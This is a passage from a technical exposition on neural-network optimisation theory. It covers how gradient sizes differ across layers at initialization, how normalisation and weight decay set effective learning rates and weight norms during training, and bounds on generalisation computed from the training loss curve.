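Homogeneity gives a stronger result that doesn't involve averages. Multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the derivative with respect to each weight by $c^{L-1}$, in every layer. Initializing with variance $1/n$ is equivalent to initializing with variance $2/n$ and dividing every weight by $\sqrt2$, so both initializations give exactly the same ratio of first-layer to last-layer gradient in any bias-free ReLU network, whatever its widths. A variance that is too small delays learning in the whole network, as it did in the chain of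 ten weights that started at 0.1, but it doesn't shrink the early layers' gradients relative to those of later layers. The lower limit on each layer's gradient, from the section on conservation laws, also relies on homogeneity.

In 2010, Glorot and Bengio found that before training, the backward signal shrinks towards the input while the spread of the weight gradients stays roughly constant across layers. They derived this for networks that behave almost linearly at the start and observed it in tanh networks with 1,000 units per layer. Once training began, the gradients became larger in the lower layers than in the upper ones.

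In *The Benefits of Over-Parameterization at Initialization in Deep ReLU Networks*, Arpit and Bengio (2019) prove that in finite-width ReLU networks initialized with weight variance $2/n$, every layer's weight gradient has a norm close to the input's length times the length of the error signal at the output. This holds with high probability for every example in a finite dataset. Like He and colleagues, they assume that the backward signal is independent of the weights and patterns below it. For ten layers and 2,000 examples, the theorem requires about 16,000 units per layer to guarantee squared gradient norms between 0.35 and 2.6 times the predicted value with 95% probability. In their experiments with ten layers and between 100 and 4,060 units per layer, the norms were roughly equal, and the match improved with width. They acknowledge that the theorem overestimates the width needed.

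Layers with equal gradient norms can change by different proportions in the first step. At width 1024, each hidden layer starts with a Frobenius norm of 45 and the output layer with a norm of about 1.4. A first step that moves every layer the same distance therefore changes the output layer 32 times as much as a hidden layer, relative to its norm.

### When the early layers do get less

The derivative of the output with respect to a layer's biases is the backward signal itself, not multiplied by any activations. With weight variance $1/n$, the biases of the first layer in the table receive a gradient about a thousandth as large as that of the output bias. Glorot and Bengio studied the backward signal as the gradient on the biases. A reader who mistakes it for the gradient on the weights will conclude that the early layers learn nothing.

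Random biases also affect the weight gradients, because they stop the activations from shrinking. If the biases have variance $C_b$, the mean square $K_l$ of a weighted sum in layer $l$ follows the recursion that Hanin (2023), in *Random Fully Connected Neural Networks as Perturbatively Solvable Hierarchies*, gives for very wide networks. For ReLUs it reads

$$K_{l+1}=C_b+\frac{n\sigma^2}{2}K_l .$$

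With $\sigma^2=1/n$ and $C_b=0.5$, $K_l$ stays at 1 once it equals 1. Suppose the input has $n$ entries with mean square 0.5. Then the activations entering every layer have the same mean squared length, but the mean square of the backward signal still halves at each layer, because the biases don't change the chance that a unit is on. With 20 hidden layers, the norm of the first layer's weight gradient is about a thousandth of the last layer's. With $\sigma^2=2/n$ and the same biases, the backward signal keeps its size and $K_l$ grows by 0.5 per layer, so the last layer's gradient norm is only about 3.3 times the first layer's.

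Glorot and Bengio start the biases at zero, as do He and colleagues, so none of this happens at the start of training.

**Saturating units.** The sigmoid function $1/(1+e^{-z})$ outputs 0.5 at $z=0$ and has a slope of at most 0.25. In a sigmoid network with small random weights, the activations therefore stay near 0.5 in every layer. With weight variance $1/n$, the length of the backward signal shrinks by a factor of about four per layer, or about a thousand over five layers. The activations don't shrink with depth to offset this, so the first layer's weight gradient is far smaller than the last layer's.

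Training can make this worse. In a sigmoid network with four hidden layers, Glorot and Bengio saw the outputs of the top hidden layer fall quickly to 0, where the slope is almost zero, and stay there until about epoch 100. With five hidden layers, the outputs never recovered. Glorot and Bengio suggest that the output layer relies on its biases early in training and pushes the still useless hidden activations towards 0, which is harmless for tanh units but makes a sigmoid's gradient almost zero. On their shape-recognition task, the five-layer sigmoid network had a test error of 82.61%, against 15.60% for a tanh network with their new starting weights.

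**Unequal widths.** Let layer $l$ have $n_l$ units and weights of variance $\sigma_l^2$. Multiplying out the forward and backward factors gives

$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\frac{\partial f}{\partial W_l}\Big\|_F^2=\frac{1}{\sigma_l^2}\;\Bigg[\frac{\|x\|^2}{2^{L-1}}\prod_{j=1}^{L-1}n_j\prod_{j=1}^{L}\sigma_j^2\Bigg].$$

The bracketed term is the same for every layer, so unequal widths alone don't make gradient size differ between layers. Width matters because the usual initialization rules use it to set the variance of the weights. If the variance is 2 divided by the number of inputs to each unit, the mean squared gradient is proportional to that number, so a layer fed by 100 units has a gradient about a third as long as one fed by 1,000. If the variance is instead 2 divided by the number of units in the layer, the mean squared gradient is proportional to the number of units.

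In a network that widens towards the output, early layers get smaller gradients than later ones, but only by the ratio of their widths, however many layers lie between them. He et al. show that the intermediate widths also cancel for the forward signals, so scaling the initial weights by either fan-in or fan-out is good enough. Arpit and Bengio drew the layer widths of a 20-layer network at random around 1,000 and found that the gradient norms moved further from the predicted value as the widths varied more.

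Using the same weight variance at every width is more damaging. He and colleagues calculate that in a network with ten convolutional layers, if all weights start with a standard deviation of 0.01, the backward signal reaching the second layer is about 17,000 times smaller than under their rule. This may explain why such networks stalled. The activations shrink by a similar factor in the forward pass, which affects the late layers too.

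### The average network and the typical one

The results so far are averages over the random weights, and an average can differ from what happens in most networks. Suppose a number is multiplied at each step by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability. Its mean never changes, but a typical sequence shrinks by about 13% per step, because one step of each kind multiplies the number by 0.75. A few sequences with many 1.5 steps grow large enough to keep the mean constant.

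A ReLU layer with variance $2/n$ does the same to the squared length of the backward signal. For Gaussian weights, the layer multiplies it by

$$X=\frac2n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\xi_i\,g_i^2,$$

where each $g_i$ is a standard Gaussian number and each $\xi_i$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The mean of $X$ is 1. Its variance is $\frac4n\big(\frac32-\frac14\big)=\frac5n$, because $\xi_ig_i^2$ has mean $\frac12$ and mean square $\frac32$. The logarithm of $X$ then has a variance of about $5/n$ and a mean of about $-5/(2n)$. The logarithms add up over the layers, so their sum is close to a Gaussian.

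This is the law that Hanin and Nica prove. For Gaussian weights and any fixed starting vector, the logarithm of the squared length, relative to its mean, is approximately Gaussian with

$$\text{mean}=-\frac{\beta}{2},\qquad \text{variance}=\beta,\qquad \beta=5\sum_{l}\frac{1}{n_l}.$$

For other weight distributions, $\beta$ contains one extra term, which comes from the first layer of the product and is small in wide networks. The table gives the law for 50 hidden layers, with the mean squared length set to 1.

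| Width | $\beta$ | Median squared length | Middle 90% of networks | Networks above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.29 | 0.02 to 3.9 | 21% |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.39 to 2.0 | 40% |

At width 100, the typical squared signal is less than a third of the average, even though the weights have exactly the right variance. At width 1,000, the average describes most networks well.

The same law applies to the weight gradients. In a network of equal widths, the squared gradient norm of every layer is a product of 50 such factors, some from the forward pass and the rest from the backward pass. The gradient norm therefore has the same distribution in every layer, and the typical shrinkage is no greater in the early layers. Within one network, the layers can still differ by chance. The ratio of the first layer's gradient norm to the last layer's has a median of about 1, and its logarithm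 has a variance of about $2\sum_l 1/n_l$ after accounting for the on-off patterns that the forward and backward passes share. One standard deviation is then a factor of 2.7 either way at width 100, and of 1.4 at width 1,000.

Hanin (2018) reaches a similar conclusion for single entries of the derivative of the outputs with respect to the inputs. The mean square of an entry doesn't depend on depth, but its mean fourth power grows exponentially in the sum of the reciprocal widths, $\sum_l 1/n_l$. Hanin therefore defines exploding and vanishing gradients by the size of the fluctuations, and proves that a family of ever deeper ReLU networks avoids them only if this sum stays finite. This requires later layers to be increasingly wide.

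For a fixed number of hidden units, the sum of the reciprocals of the hidden-layer widths is smallest when all layers are equally wide. Three layers of 100 units give 0.03, while layers of 250, 25 and 25 units give 0.084, because the two narrow layers add more to the sum than the wide layer removes. Hanin reports an experiment on MNIST, with 100 training runs for each architecture, in which the sum was a good predictor of how many epochs a network needed to reach 20% accuracy. This result covers only the start of training, since guessing among ten digits already gives about 10%.

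The effect also occurs in networks with tanh-like activations. Hanin (2023) proves that when these networks are initialized at a suitable scale, the variance of the gradient for a first-layer weight grows in proportion to $L/n$, the ratio of depth to width, which he calls the network's effective depth. A network with 50 layers of 1,000 units has the same effective depth as one with 5 layers of 100.

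### Inputs that become alike

Preserving the size of the signals doesn't preserve what they carry. Let $\theta_l$ be the angle between the activations of two different inputs after $l$ layers. In an infinitely wide ReLU network,

$$\cos\theta_{l+1}=\frac{\sin\theta_l+(\pi-\theta_l)\cos\theta_l}{\pi}.$$

The angle between two inputs shrinks with every layer. Two inputs at right angles are 71° apart after one layer, 29° after ten and about 9° after fifty. If $\theta_l$ is the angle after layer $l$, then $\theta_{l+1}\approx\theta_l-\theta_l^2/(3\pi)$ for small angles, so the angle shrinks like $3\pi/l$.

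Jakub and Nica (2023) show in *Depth Degeneracy in Neural Networks* that the angle θ between two inputs falls faster in networks of finite width than in infinitely wide ones, and eventually falls exponentially. Each layer of width $n$ lowers the average of $\log\sin^2\theta$ by roughly an extra $2/n$. At width 100, their formula gives a typical angle of about 6° after fifty layers, compared with 9° at infinite width. The angle also varies between random initializations, with one standard deviation changing it by a factor of up to about 2.7 in either direction. An untrained deep network therefore sends all inputs of the same length to nearly the same output.

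To see whether this matters for training, Jakub and Nica trained 45 architectures ten times each on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (a similar set of clothing images) and CIFAR-10. Architectures with a smaller predicted angle at the start tended to have lower test accuracy. Each run lasted only one epoch, so the experiment doesn't show whether these architectures only train more slowly or also end up worse.

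The angles also change which layers receive the larger gradient, because training averages the gradient over examples. The gradients of two examples at layer $l$ add up fully if they point the same way and only partly otherwise. For two inputs of equal length in a very wide network, the cosine of the angle between these gradients is

$$\cos\theta_{l-1}\prod_{j=l}^{L-1}\Big(1-\frac{\theta_{j-1}}{\pi}\Big).$$

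The first factor compares the two inputs' activations entering the layer. The product compares their backward signals, and each factor in it is the probability that a unit that is on for one input is also on for the other. The calculation uses ten hidden layers and 100 inputs of equal length, all at right angles to one another. The last two columns give the length of the averaged gradient relative to that of a single example's gradient.

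| Weight layer | Cosine between two examples' gradients | All errors equal | Half the errors positive, half negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 11 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.04 |

If the network's output is too low on every example, the late layers' gradients are nine times as large as the first layer's. If the errors are evenly split between positive and negative, as with two equally common classes, the late layers' gradients cancel and the first layer's gradient is nearly three times as large as the last layer's. So even if all layers have equal gradients on each example, whether the early layers get larger or smaller gradients overall depends on the labels. Real images are much more alike than perpendicular vectors, so the first layer's gradient differs less from the others.

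### Depth and width growing together

Theories of very wide networks usually let the width go to infinity first. In that limit the weights barely move during training, and the network behaves like a linear model whose features are its weight gradients at the start. Its prediction for a new input depends only on how similar that input's gradient is to the training examples' gradients.

In a very deep network these similarities all become equal. The angles behave like $3\pi/l$, so the cosine in the formula above tends to $(l/L)^3$ for any two distinct inputs that don't point in the same direction. Every layer's gradient has the same length, so the cosine for the whole network is the average over the layers, which is $\frac14$. A new input is equally similar to all $N$ training examples, so a model fitted perfectly to the training labels predicts the sum of the labels divided by $N+3$ for every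 new input, which is nearly the average label.

St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, show that this collapse is avoidable if the depth and the stopping time of training both scale suitably with the size of the dataset. The predictions of an infinitely wide ReLU network then remain sensible. Their theorem covers any set of distinct inputs of length 1. It still assumes that the width is far larger than the depth, so it excludes the random fluctuations described in the previous subsections.

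Other recent work lets depth and width grow at the same rate, which brings the fluctuations back. The depth at which they matter depends on the architecture. In a fully connected network, they become important when depth is proportional to width. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, proves that in a linear recurrent network, which applies the same random matrix at every step, they become important much earlier, when the number of steps is proportional to the square root of the width. Bar and colleagues had shown in 2025 that the signal explodes when the number of steps is well beyond that point, and Seleznova gives an exact formula. For complex Gaussian weights of variance $1/n$ and a width of 1,000, the mean squared signal is 1.3 times its starting value after 50 steps and about 14 times after 100. The same formula applies to the backward signal. In a linear network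 with a new random matrix at each layer, the mean squared signal would stay exactly at its starting value. In Seleznova's experiments, the signal grew even faster in recurrent networks with ReLUs than in linear ones.

For convolutional networks there are only measurements so far. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling*, drew 1,000 random tanh networks for each of many architectures, with 2 to 32 layers and 16 to 256 channels. They computed the squared length of the gradient with respect to all the weights and biases, and compared its spread across networks with its mean. When the weights started at the scale that keeps signals stable, the spread depended mainly on the number of layers divided by the number of channels, much as in fully connected networks. With smaller starting weights the spread stayed low at every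 depth. (Residual networks with suitably scaled blocks escape the effect, since depth and width can go to infinity there in either order.)

Matveev and colleagues then trained networks to tell aeroplanes from frogs, and tracked how much the similarities between the examples' gradients changed from their starting values. The changes generally grew with the ratio of layers to channels, even with small starting weights, where the gradients had hardly varied between random draws. At 256 channels, the change grew about tenfold with depth, while the spread between random draws at the start stayed almost the same. Gradients that are stable across random draws at the start can therefore still change during training.

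## How growing weights change the gradients during training

The gradients of a randomly initialized network apply only to the first training step. As training continues, the weights grow and the output becomes more sensitive to each of them. The loss also becomes less sensitive to the output as the network fits the data.

For a single example, the gradient of the loss with respect to a layer's weights is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output times the gradient of the output with respect to those weights. The first factor is the same number for every layer, while the second grows with the other layers' weights.

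The table follows a chain of five equal weights on the single example $x=1$ with label $+1$, under cross-entropy.

| Each weight | Output | Output gradient, per weight | Size of loss derivative | Loss gradient, per weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.49 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 5.1 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 |
| 2 | 32 | 16 | $1.3\times10^{-14}$ | $2\times10^{-13}$ |

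For examples that the network already fits, the loss gradient first rises and then collapses as the weights grow, because the output gradient grows as a power of the weights while the loss derivative falls exponentially with the output. The gradient does not collapse for other examples. With weights of 1.5, an example with the wrong label has a loss derivative near 1 and a gradient of 5.1 per weight, about 2,000 times that of the fitted example.

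Squared error produces the same steepening without the divergence. Fitting a target of 10 takes weights of 1.58, where the gradient of the output with respect to each weight is 6.3. The loss gradient is zero at this fit, but the curvature is 199, compared with 5 for a target of 1. Gradient descent can therefore settle there only if its step size is below $2/199\approx0.01$, whereas the limit for a target of 1 is 0.4.

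### Layers with normalisation

Most current networks contain normalisation layers, which change how a layer's weights affect its gradient. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's values on each example and divides by their standard deviation. RMSNorm, a simpler version, only divides by the root mean square. If normalisation comes directly after a weight matrix $W$, doubling $W$ doubles both the values and the number they are divided by, so the network's output doesn't change.

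When normalisation makes the loss independent of the scale of a layer's weights $W$, the gradient is perpendicular to $W$, because moving along $W$ leaves the loss the same. Without normalisation, the inner product of a layer's weights with the gradient of the output with respect to those weights equals the output. With normalisation, the gradient is also inversely proportional to the weight norm. Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* by noting that adding $cE$ to $cW$ has the same effect on the loss as adding $E$ to $W$, so the gradient at $cW$ is $1/c$ times the gradient at $W$.

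Under gradient flow the norm of such a layer never changes. A finite step of size $\eta$ along a perpendicular gradient $G$ always lengthens the weights, by Pythagoras:

$$\|W-\eta G\|_F^2=\|W\|_F^2+\eta^2\|G\|_F^2 .$$

Suppose the norm starts at 1, the step size is 0.5, and the gradient would have length 2 at norm 1 in every direction.

| Step | Norm before | Gradient length | Step length | Norm after | Turn in direction |
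|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1.41 | 45° |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 1.58 | 27° |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1.26 | 0.63 | 1.70 | 22° |

The function depends only on the direction of the weights, which changes less with each step as their norm grows. The norm grows like the fourth root of the number of steps. After 10,000 steps it is about 12, and a step turns the weights by only 0.4°, even though the step size is constant.

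The same mechanism corrects steps that are too long. With a step size of 5, the first step has length 10 and turns the weights by 84°, but it also raises the norm to 10, so the second step turns them by only 6°. Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, call this self-quenching and show that it is weaker in Adam than in SGD. Adam's step length hardly depends on the size of the gradient, so doubling the weight norm halves the relative step (the step's length divided by the weight norm), whereas under SGD it cuts it to a quarter.

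### Effective learning rates across layers

A layer's effective learning rate measures how fast its weights move relative to their size. It is usually defined as $\eta/\|W\|^2$ for SGD and $\eta/\|W\|$ for Adam. Comparing layers under SGD also requires the size of each layer's gradient, which the relative step includes.

Suppose the example has a second layer whose gradient is a hundred times smaller, 0.02 at norm 1. Its first relative step is 0.01, compared with 1 for the first layer. After 10,000 steps, the relative step is about 0.006 for the second layer and 0.007 for the first, because the first layer's larger gradient made its weights grow much more, which slowed it down. Once a layer's norm has grown well beyond its initial value, its relative step after $t$ steps is close to $1/\sqrt{2t}$, whatever the size of the gradient.

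*On the Weight Dynamics of Deep Normalized Networks* proves, for a model of normalised networks, that the ratios between the layers' effective learning rates converge to 1 at any constant learning rate, even if the gradients explode at the start. However, a step taken above a critical learning rate, which depends only on the current effective rates, widens the differences between layers. The paper uses this to design a warm-up schedule that quickly evens out the effective rates, and finds that uneven rates are most clearly linked to poor training in very deep networks.

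Normalisation can largely compensate for weak gradients in some layers, but this takes time. In the example, the slower layer needs thousands of steps to catch up, and by then the first layer's weights have made most of their change in direction.

### Weight decay sets the pace

In practice, most training also uses weight decay, which shrinks the weights by a small fraction at each step:

$$W\leftarrow(1-\eta\lambda)\,W-\eta\,U,$$

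where $U$ is the gradient or the direction that an optimiser such as Adam computes from it. AdamW is Adam with this form of decay.

In a normalised layer under SGD, each step adds $\eta^2\|G\|_F^2$ to the squared norm and the decay removes about $2\eta\lambda\|W\|_F^2$. The two balance when

$$\frac{\|G\|_F}{\|W\|_F}=\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta}},\qquad\text{so the relative step is}\quad \sqrt{2\eta\lambda}.$$

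*Spherical Motion Dynamics* (2020) credits van Laarhoven (2017) with this result. With weight decay $\lambda=0.01$, the first layer in the example settles at a norm of 3.16 and the second at 0.32. Each layer's relative step is then 0.1, fourteen times the first layer's relative step after 10,000 training steps without decay.

The gradient's size has dropped out, so every normalised layer should reach the same ratio of gradient to weights. Defazio (2025) tested this in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* by training ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on ImageNet photographs. The training used SGD with a constant step size of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001. The layers' ratios differed at first but quickly converged to the predicted value of 0.045 and stayed there.

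It is hard to see how weight decay could limit the complexity of networks like these, because shrinking a normalised layer doesn't change the function. In *Effective Learning Rate Governs Loss Dynamics in Language Model Pretraining*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether decay instead works by keeping the effective learning rate up. They trained pairs of language models with different learning rates and weight norms but the same ratio of learning rate to weight norm at every step. In the median of 26 comparisons, the two loss curves differed by 0.0025 on average, whereas changing only the random seed moved the loss by 0.011 to 0.016. When they removed decay from a run and adjusted its learning rate to restore the ratio, the loss stayed within 0.005 of the original on average.

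The theory doesn't fully explain this agreement, since transformers, which current language models use, are only approximately insensitive to weight scale. Holding some of the trainable scaling factors in the normalisation layers constant should have made the theory fit better, but the match became worse when Liu and colleagues did this.

Wen and colleagues found the same pattern with a different method. Two AdamW runs with the same product $\eta\lambda$ but a twofold difference in step size had nearly identical training losses, and the norms of the matrices they tracked were about twice as large in the run with the larger steps. This is awkward for norm-based bounds because the norm of a normalised layer depends mostly on the training settings, and one can change it without changing any predictions.

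### Rising gradients and loss spikes

Most training runs lower the step size $\eta$ towards the end, which raises the predicted ratio of gradient to weights. Cutting $\eta$ to a hundredth of its peak raises this ratio tenfold. In a 120-million-parameter language model, Defazio saw the gradient norm more than double late in training. The proposed fix multiplies the weight decay by the current step size divided by the peak one, which keeps the predicted ratio constant. It removed most of the increase and lowered the loss. Wen and colleagues observed the same effect layer by layer in a 1.2-billion-parameter model, where the gradients rose as the weights shrank.

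A gradient that grows late in training does not necessarily mean that the network fits the data worse. The gradient can also grow because the weight norm has shrunk, even if the fit is equally good and the loss changes by the same amount per degree that the weights rotate.

Strong decay can also make training unstable. The curvature of the loss in a normalised layer is proportional to $1/\|W\|^2$, so halving the norm quadruples it. Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, combine this with the rule that gradient descent is unstable when the curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. If $\rho$ is the curvature at norm 1, the layer becomes unstable when its norm falls below

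$$c^*=\sqrt{\frac{\eta\rho}{2}} .$$

Weight decay can push the norm that low because it continues even when the data are nearly fitted and the gradients are too small to offset it. Li and colleagues trained networks with four hidden layers on MNIST at several strengths of decay. Under strong decay, the loss jumped repeatedly in networks with batch or layer normalisation, but not in networks with neither. For normalised networks on MNIST and on a small regression task, the large jumps coincided with periods when a layer's norm stayed below a threshold of this form, based on the curvature along the gradient.

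In a 187-million-parameter transformer, stronger decay again produced more spikes. Turning decay off for the feed-forward blocks, the two-layer networks inside a transformer, made spikes rarer and lowered the loss. But the transformer sweep used decay strengths of 0, 0.5 and 1, and 0.1 is more usual, so the experiment doesn't show that spikes in ordinary runs have this cause.

The balance between growth and decay may be unstable. Amin and colleagues exactly solved a normalised linear regression with uncorrelated inputs, full-batch gradient descent and constant settings. If decay shrinks the weights by 1% per step, the balance requires the weight vector to jump back and forth across the best direction by 8° each time. In this model, any small deviation from that state grows, so the run never settles into it. The equilibrium formula can still be a good average for noisy training of large networks,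 as in Defazio's measurements.

### Low rank

Weight decay also tends to lower the rank of the weight matrices, which matters for the generalisation bounds because they are loosest for matrices that spread their norm over many directions. At a point where training with decay has come to rest, the decay and the loss gradient cancel:

$$\lambda W_l=-\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Loss}}{\partial W_l}.$$

The right-hand side is an average of one rank-one matrix per example, so if a few examples dominate the average, the layer's weight matrix must be close to low rank. Taking the inner product of both sides with $W_l$ shows that all layers of a homogeneous network have the same Frobenius norm.

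*Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks* (Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori, 2025) proves these results for gradient descent on smooth networks and gives a lower bound on the average ratio of spectral to Frobenius norm. The bound is weak at ordinary strengths of weight decay. With five layers, $\lambda=10^{-4}$ and a training loss of 0.01, it guarantees an average ratio of at least 0.02, but every $1024\times1024$ matrix has a ratio of at least 0.03.

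Experiments show a clearer effect. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) reports that fully connected networks trained on a regression dataset developed low-rank weights only when weight decay was strong enough (0.001, but not 0.0001 or below). *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) finds that stronger decay lowers the rank further, but that too much drives the norms to zero. Moderate decay could improve performance.

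In language models, whether weight matrices appear low-rank depends on the measure. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori found that the Frobenius norms of weight matrices in several pretrained models were only a small multiple of their spectral norms. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that attention matrices are nearly full-rank at the default weight decay of 0.1, while a decay of 1.0 roughly halves the rank of one type of attention matrix. These findings are compatible because a matrix can have a few large stretch factors and many small ones that still count towards the rank.

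### Residual connections

Write a residual block as $h+F(h)$, where $F$ is the part that the skip connection bypasses, called the branch. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of $F$, the backward signal passes through the block as

$$\delta_{\text{in}}=(I+J^{\top})\,\delta_{\text{out}}.$$

The identity matrix $I$ carries the signal back unchanged, whatever the branch does. Multiplying out the factors for many blocks gives a sum over all routes through the network, one of which skips every branch.

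In a scalar example where each plain layer or residual branch multiplies the signal by 0.1, fifty plain layers multiply it by $10^{-50}$, while fifty residual blocks multiply it by $1.1^{50}\approx117$. With a branch factor of $-0.1$, the residual blocks shrink the signal to $0.9^{50}\approx0.005$ of its original size. The identity term prevents the extreme collapse of the plain layers, but the signal can still shrink, and it can explode as the weights grow. At a branch factor of 0.3, fifty blocks multiply it by about 500,000.

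Normalisation inside the branch limits this growth. In the design Liu and colleagues describe, each block computes $h+F(\mathrm{Norm}(h))$, so the branch's output doesn't grow with $h$ and its derivative is proportional to $1/\|h\|$. If $h$ starts with length 1 and each of fifty random linear branches adds a vector of length about 1 in a new direction, the squared length of $h$ entering block $l$ is about $l$, and the block multiplies the mean squared backward signal by about $1+1/l$. Over blocks 2 to 50 these factors multiply to about 25, compared with $2^{49}$ without normalisation. Since the branches' inputs all have the same length, the first block's weight gradient is about five times as long as the last block's, so the early blocks don't have small gradients at the start of training.

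The unscaled skip signal breaks the conservation law between blocks, and it is also one reason these networks are only approximately insensitive to weight scale.

### Norm growth in transformers

Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training*, examined 104 saved checkpoints of T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. They found that its weight norm grew in proportion to the square root of the number of training steps, and that the norm grew faster in later layers.

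The growth of the weight norm depends on the direction of the updates. If each update pointed along the weights, as the theory of homogeneous networks under cross-entropy predicts for late training, the norm could grow much faster than the square root of the step count. If the updates were perpendicular to the weights and about the same length at every step, their squared lengths would add up and the norm would grow as the square root. The cosine between update and weights rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell to nearly zero, which supports the second explanation. Under this explanation, later layers grow faster because their updates are longer, but the relative step in every layer still approaches one over the square root of the step count.

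In their preliminary experiments, the norms also grew under standard weight decay. In more recent and much longer runs, growth eventually stops in some matrices. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes training a 1.6-billion-parameter language model on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), using AdamW with a weight decay of 0.1. In a transformer's attention layers, query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens the model draws on, and value matrices determine what it takes from them. The norms of the query and key matrices stopped growing after 120 to 180 billion tokens, when decay began to dominate. The norms of the value matrices kept growing throughout training at a slowing rate, and again grew faster in later layers.

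This model's gradients stayed moderate, with a median norm of 0.13 for the full gradient. The training code clipped the gradient when its norm exceeded 1, which happened in only 0.16% of steps after the warm-up.

Controlling the weight norm matters more with Muon, because every full-rank update to a matrix has the same length however small the gradient is. Glentis, Li and Hong (2026) prove in *MuonGS* that without weight decay the norm can grow linearly with the number of steps. The sum of the effective learning rates then grows only logarithmically, which limits how far the weights can still move relative to their size. With weight decay or a fixed norm, the sum grows linearly.

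There are now several alternatives to constant weight decay. Wen and colleagues fix each matrix's norm and the length of its relative step. At 1.2 billion parameters, their version of Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with 20–30% greater token efficiency, compared with about 10% for Muon with decay. When they deepened small models from 4 to 512 layers, the best learning rate for their version changed by a factor of about 1.4, compared with about 3 for AdamW and 4 for Muon with decay. Glentis and colleagues instead remove only the part of each update that points along the weights, which lets the norm grow, but no faster than the square root of the number of steps. In long runs, their method had lower validation loss than the fixed-norm version of Muon.

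Weight decay can affect weight norms long after it ends. *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining* (2026) applied decay only early in training. When decay was removed from a 1.4-billion-parameter model, the norms were 12–16% of those in a run without decay, and at the end of training they were still only 60–66% as large. In a smaller model, the relative steps also remained larger until the end.

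## Bounds computed from the training path

The weights can only grow while the gradient is non-zero, and the gradient depends on how badly the network still fits the data. The initial weights and the loss during training therefore give an upper limit on how large the weights can become. This limit can replace the unknown norms in the complexity term of a generalisation bound.

### From the loss curve to the layer norms

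Wang and Ma carry this out for squared error. Under gradient flow, the inner-product identity makes every layer's squared Frobenius norm grow at the same rate, $-\frac2N\sum_i(f(x_i)-y_i)f(x_i)$. Let $r$ be the root mean square error on the training set, so that the loss is $r^2/2$, and let $C$ be the largest size of any target. Writing $f$ as $(f-y)+y$ splits the rate into $-2r^2$ and a cross term, which the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality limits to $2rC$. Therefore

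$$\frac{d}{dt}\|W_l\|_F^2\;\le\;2r\,(C-r).$$

The right-hand side is zero when the network fits the data perfectly, and also when $r=C$, as for a network that outputs 0 when all the targets are $\pm C$. It is largest halfway between, at $C^2/2$. Wang and Ma call its integral over training the cumulative loss, $\mathrm{CL}(T)$. If every layer starts with a squared norm of about $\kappa^2$, no layer ends with more than $\kappa^2+\mathrm{CL}(T)$. Putting this into the bound of Golowich and colleagues gives, for inputs of length at most 1 and bounded outputs,

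$$\text{generalisation gap}\;\lesssim\;\frac{\sqrt{2L\log2}+1}{\sqrt N}\,\big(\kappa^2+\mathrm{CL}(T)\big)^{L/2}+\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. (Wang and Ma write the exponent as $(L+1)/2$ because their $L$ counts only hidden layers.) The width of the network doesn't appear.

The bound is smaller when training is faster. Suppose the targets have size 1 and the error falls as $r=e^{-t/\tau}$, so that the cumulative loss over the whole run is $\tau$. With five layers, 50,000 examples and $\kappa=1$, the first term is 0.09 for $\tau=1$ and 6.5 for $\tau=10$, so training ten times more slowly makes the bound about 70 times larger.

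After training, however, the layer norms can be measured directly. Under gradient flow they never exceed the limit from the cumulative loss, so using them instead gives a bound that is at least as tight. The cumulative loss can also keep rising after the weights have stopped changing. If gradient flow gets stuck at an error of 0.1, the limit still grows by 0.18 per unit of time. Wang and Ma's approach adds a reason for the norms to be small, which is that the network fitted the data quickly.

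Each finite step adds a term to the squared norm. To control these terms, Wang and Ma lower the step size in blocks of $T_0$ steps, using $\eta/k^{\alpha}$ in block $k$, with $L/(L+1) < \alpha \le 1$. For SGD, they bound only the expected squared norm. The corresponding bound for a single run has an extra factor of $1+\rho$ inside the power and holds with probability of only about $\rho/(1+\rho)$. For 90% probability, $\rho$ must be 9, which multiplies the bound by 100 for four layers and by 100 million for sixteen.

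### The cumulative loss in experiments

Wang and Ma computed the bound for a three-layer network trained on a smooth function of three variables and a four-layer network trained to distinguish zeros from ones in MNIST. They trained both with SGD in batches of 2,000. The bounds rose slowly, stayed close to their initial values and changed little with width or learning rate. Wang and Ma describe them as non-vacuous, which is plausible for networks this shallow. With four layers and 10,000 examples, the first term stays below 1 as long as $\kappa^2+\mathrm{CL}$ is below about 5.5.

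For deeper networks, they report only the cumulative loss. They trained VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers, on CIFAR-10 for a million steps at a constant learning rate of 0.1, which doesn't follow the theorem's schedule. The cumulative loss of the 16-layer network rose with the share of noisy labels and with the number of classes, as a useful complexity measure should. On two classes, it rose from 6.60 with no noisy labels to 21.20 at 20% and 50.57 at 80%. On all ten classes, it was 26.08.

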